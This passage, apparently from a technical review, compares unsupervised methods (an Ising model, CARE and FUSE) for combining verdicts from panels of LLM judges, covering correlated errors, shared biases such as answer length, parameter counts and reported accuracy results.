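The number $h_j$ reflects how readily judge $j$ accepts, and $W_{jk}$ describes the link between judges $j$ and $k$. A positive $W_{jk}$ makes it more likely that both accept, and a negative one makes it less likely. If every $W_{jk}$ is zero, the judges are conditionally independent.

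In the simpler version of the model, the links are the same for right and wrong answers, so they cancel in Bayes' rule and leave an ordinary weighted vote with corrected weights. The correlated pair fits this version exactly. The true accuracies give log-odds weights of 2.20, 0.85 and 0.41, and the corrected weights are 2.20, 0.80 and 0.11. The 0.6 verifier loses most of its weight because it largely repeats the 0.7 verifier. In such a small panel, both sets of weights give the same decisions.

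The more general model lets the dependence between verifiers differ between right and wrong answers. Whether two verifiers agree is then evidence about whether an answer is right, beyond what their individual votes provide, so no weighted vote can represent the best rule.

Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that ignoring such links can cause errors that never disappear, however many judges vote. In their example, verdicts on a wrong answer are only loosely linked, but verdicts on a right answer move together. Usually nearly all the judges accept it, but sometimes nearly all reject it. Each judge still beats chance. A rule that assumes independence treats the mass rejection as overwhelming evidence that the answer is wrong. With enough judges, its error rate approaches

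$$\pi(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the probability that a right answer gets the mass acceptance. The error rate of the full model approaches zero. For the two settings that the researchers simulated, the formula gives limits of about 4% and 8%.

In the first setting, about 84% of the judges reject a wrong answer, and about 98% reject a right answer when the judging goes badly. The full model therefore does best by accepting an answer because almost every judge rejected it. This is correct if the model is exactly right, but a developer who estimated the links slightly wrongly could accept clearly wrong answers.

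A second theorem gives a similar result for judges who share a hidden influence, such as item difficulty. When that influence is weak, its effect is approximately that of an Ising model with the same links for right and wrong answers.

In a numerical example with three judges, the true probability that the label is 1 is 0.04 for one pattern of verdicts, but a rule that uses every judge's correct error rates and assumes independence gives 0.97. This pattern occurs on only about one item in 400, and two of the three judges are worse than chance. Over all eight possible patterns, the paper's table of probabilities implies an accuracy of 86.2% for the best rule and 83.8% for the one that assumes independence.

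### Fitting the Ising model

Without labels, the method alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the parameters, as Dawid and Skene's does. Computing the exact likelihood requires summing over all possible patterns of verdicts, which is impractical for large panels. Balasubramanian and colleagues replace it with a *pseudo-likelihood*, which measures how well the model predicts each judge's verdict from the other judges' verdicts. Each round then fits ordinary weighted logistic regressions.

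The model has many more parameters than one that assumes independence:

| Numbers to estimate | 3 judges | 6 judges | 33 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 7 | 13 | 67 |
| Same links for right and wrong answers | 10 | 28 | 595 |
| Different links | 13 | 43 | 1,123 |

Three judges produce eight patterns of verdicts, whose frequencies supply only seven independent numbers. Without labels or further assumptions, those numbers can't determine either version with links, so the Ising model could not have corrected for the misleading agreement in the panel of three.

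In one set of simulations with six independent judges and 200 items, estimated weights beat equal votes when some judges were poor, with 72.6% accuracy against 59.7% in one case and 61.1% against 52.0% in another. When all six were good, the difference was 0.2 points. These results confirm that estimating weights works when judges are independent. As the paper describes the simulations with dependent judges, both rules used the true parameters, so those tests illustrate the theorems but don't show whether a developer could learn the parameters.

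The six judges in the tests on real data were two Claude models, two Llama 4 models, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1. They decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic, and whether a summary was good. The models that combined their decisions learned from between 1,000 and 3,000 unlabeled items.

| Accuracy | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
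| Weights assuming independence | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Ising model, same links | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Ising model, different links | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

The Ising model with different links gained 7 or 8 points over the independence-based weights, and the one with the same links gained 3 to 6. The independence-based weights beat equal votes on all three tasks. However, the researchers tuned the methods' settings by hand for the best performance, which generally requires knowing the answers and may have favoured the models with more settings. The comparison also omits the best single judge, which beat every weighting method on three of the four datasets in Kohli's study. All three tasks classify separate items, so they do not test choosing among answers to the same question.

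### CARE and hidden biases

Judges may share errors because they all respond to the same irrelevant feature, such as an answer's length or style. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) call such a feature a confounder. Their method tries to estimate quality and the confounders separately, again without labels.

For continuous scores, CARE starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix. An entry of zero there means that two judges' scores are unrelated once all the other judges' scores are known, provided the scores are normally distributed. CARE splits this matrix into two parts:

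$$\Sigma^{-1}=S-L.$$

The matrix $S$ contains the direct links between judges, which CARE assumes are few. The matrix $L$ contains the effects of the hidden variables and has a simple structure if there are only a few of them. The eigenvectors of $L$ show how strongly each judge responds to each hidden variable.

CARE must then identify which hidden variable represents quality. By default it picks the one that accounts for the most shared variation, assuming that judges respond more strongly to quality than to anything else they have in common. Zhao and colleagues also suggest using a small set of answers rated by people, or choosing the variable that affects the judges most evenly.

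A second version handles yes/no verdicts and other cases with distinct classes. It divides the judges into three groups that are independent once both quality and the confounder are known, then uses third-order averages, much as FUSE does. It has four classes of answer instead of FUSE's two. If the confounder is length, for example, the classes are right and long, right and short, wrong and long, and wrong and short. The probability that an answer is right is then the probability that it is right and long plus the probability that it is right and short.

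Zhao and colleagues show that the number of items required grows roughly in proportion to the number of judges, and with the inverse square of the rarest class's share of the data. If correct, short answers are the rarest class and make up 2% of the data instead of 10%, the bound on the number of items is 25 times as high.

The guarantee for continuous scores assumes that the judges' responses to different hidden variables are orthogonal, meaning that their products sum to zero across the panel. A bias shared by the whole panel violates this assumption. If every judge gives higher scores to better answers and also to longer ones, all the products are positive, so they can't sum to zero. Zhao and colleagues prove that small departures from orthogonality do little harm, but this one may be large. In the extreme case, every judge responds to quality and length in the same proportion, so the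 scores reflect only a weighted sum of the two and no method can separate them.

Here is an example of a bias that affects only some judges. Ten judges respond to quality with strength 0.5, and four of them also respond to length with strength 1. Quality, length and each judge's independent noise all have a standard deviation of 1. If CARE treats length as a hidden variable and not as a set of direct links between the four judges, the leading eigenvector gives those four almost four times as much weight as the others:

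| Combined score | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|
| CARE's default choice | 0.52 |
| CARE's other eigenvector | 0.60 |
| Equal average | 0.70 |
| Best possible weights | 0.79 |

Using human ratings to pick the right eigenvector would help, but in this case the result would still be worse than an unweighted average.

Zhao and colleagues report that CARE reduced error by up to 26.8% on 12 public benchmarks covering scoring, classification and preferences between pairs of answers. An earlier version of the paper, *From Many Voices to One*, reported a reduction of up to 25.15% and also added cheap scoring programs to the panel. Both figures are the largest reductions found, so they don't show what a typical user would gain.

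### Comparing the three methods

| | FUSE | Ising model | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Scores or verdicts | Verdicts | Scores, verdicts or preferences |
| Unlabelled data | 50 or 100 candidates per question in its tests, pooled if necessary | 1,000 to 3,000 items for six judges in its tests | More with more judges or a rare class |
| Assumption about dependence | Thresholds can make any three verifiers nearly independent | Links between pairs describe all dependence | Few direct links and few hidden variables |
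| How it identifies correctness | Most verifiers beat chance | Depends on where the fitting starts | Strongest shared variable, by default |
| Main fitting work | Threshold search and one regression | Repeated regressions for every judge | Matrix or tensor decomposition |

Running the verifiers is likely to take far more compute than fitting the weights. Lee and colleagues needed no graphics processors to run FUSE on existing scores, and they say its main limitation is the burden of querying many different verifier models.

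Of the three methods, FUSE has the most relevant evidence for choosing among model answers, because Lee and colleagues tested it on best-of-N selection. It also estimates the fewest dependence parameters, which matters when each question has only 100 candidates. The Ising model is more plausible for a small panel that judges thousands of similar items. CARE is better suited to judges with different known biases than to judges who all have the same bias.

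Balasubramanian and colleagues recommend starting with the independence model and adding links only if correlations remain after allowing for uncertainty about the labels. They also suggest fitting the model from several random starting points to see whether the results are stable. These checks can reveal a poor fit, but a model that has learned to detect length may fit perfectly and give the same result every time.

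A small labelled set can reveal that mistake. If the inferred labels were unrelated to correctness and half the answers were right, they would match about 50% of the true labels, with a standard error of 9 points for 30 independent answers. A match of 80% would be strong evidence that the inferred labels are related to correctness. Thirty labels are too few to set 33 weights, but they are enough to detect that a panel has been ranking answers in reverse.
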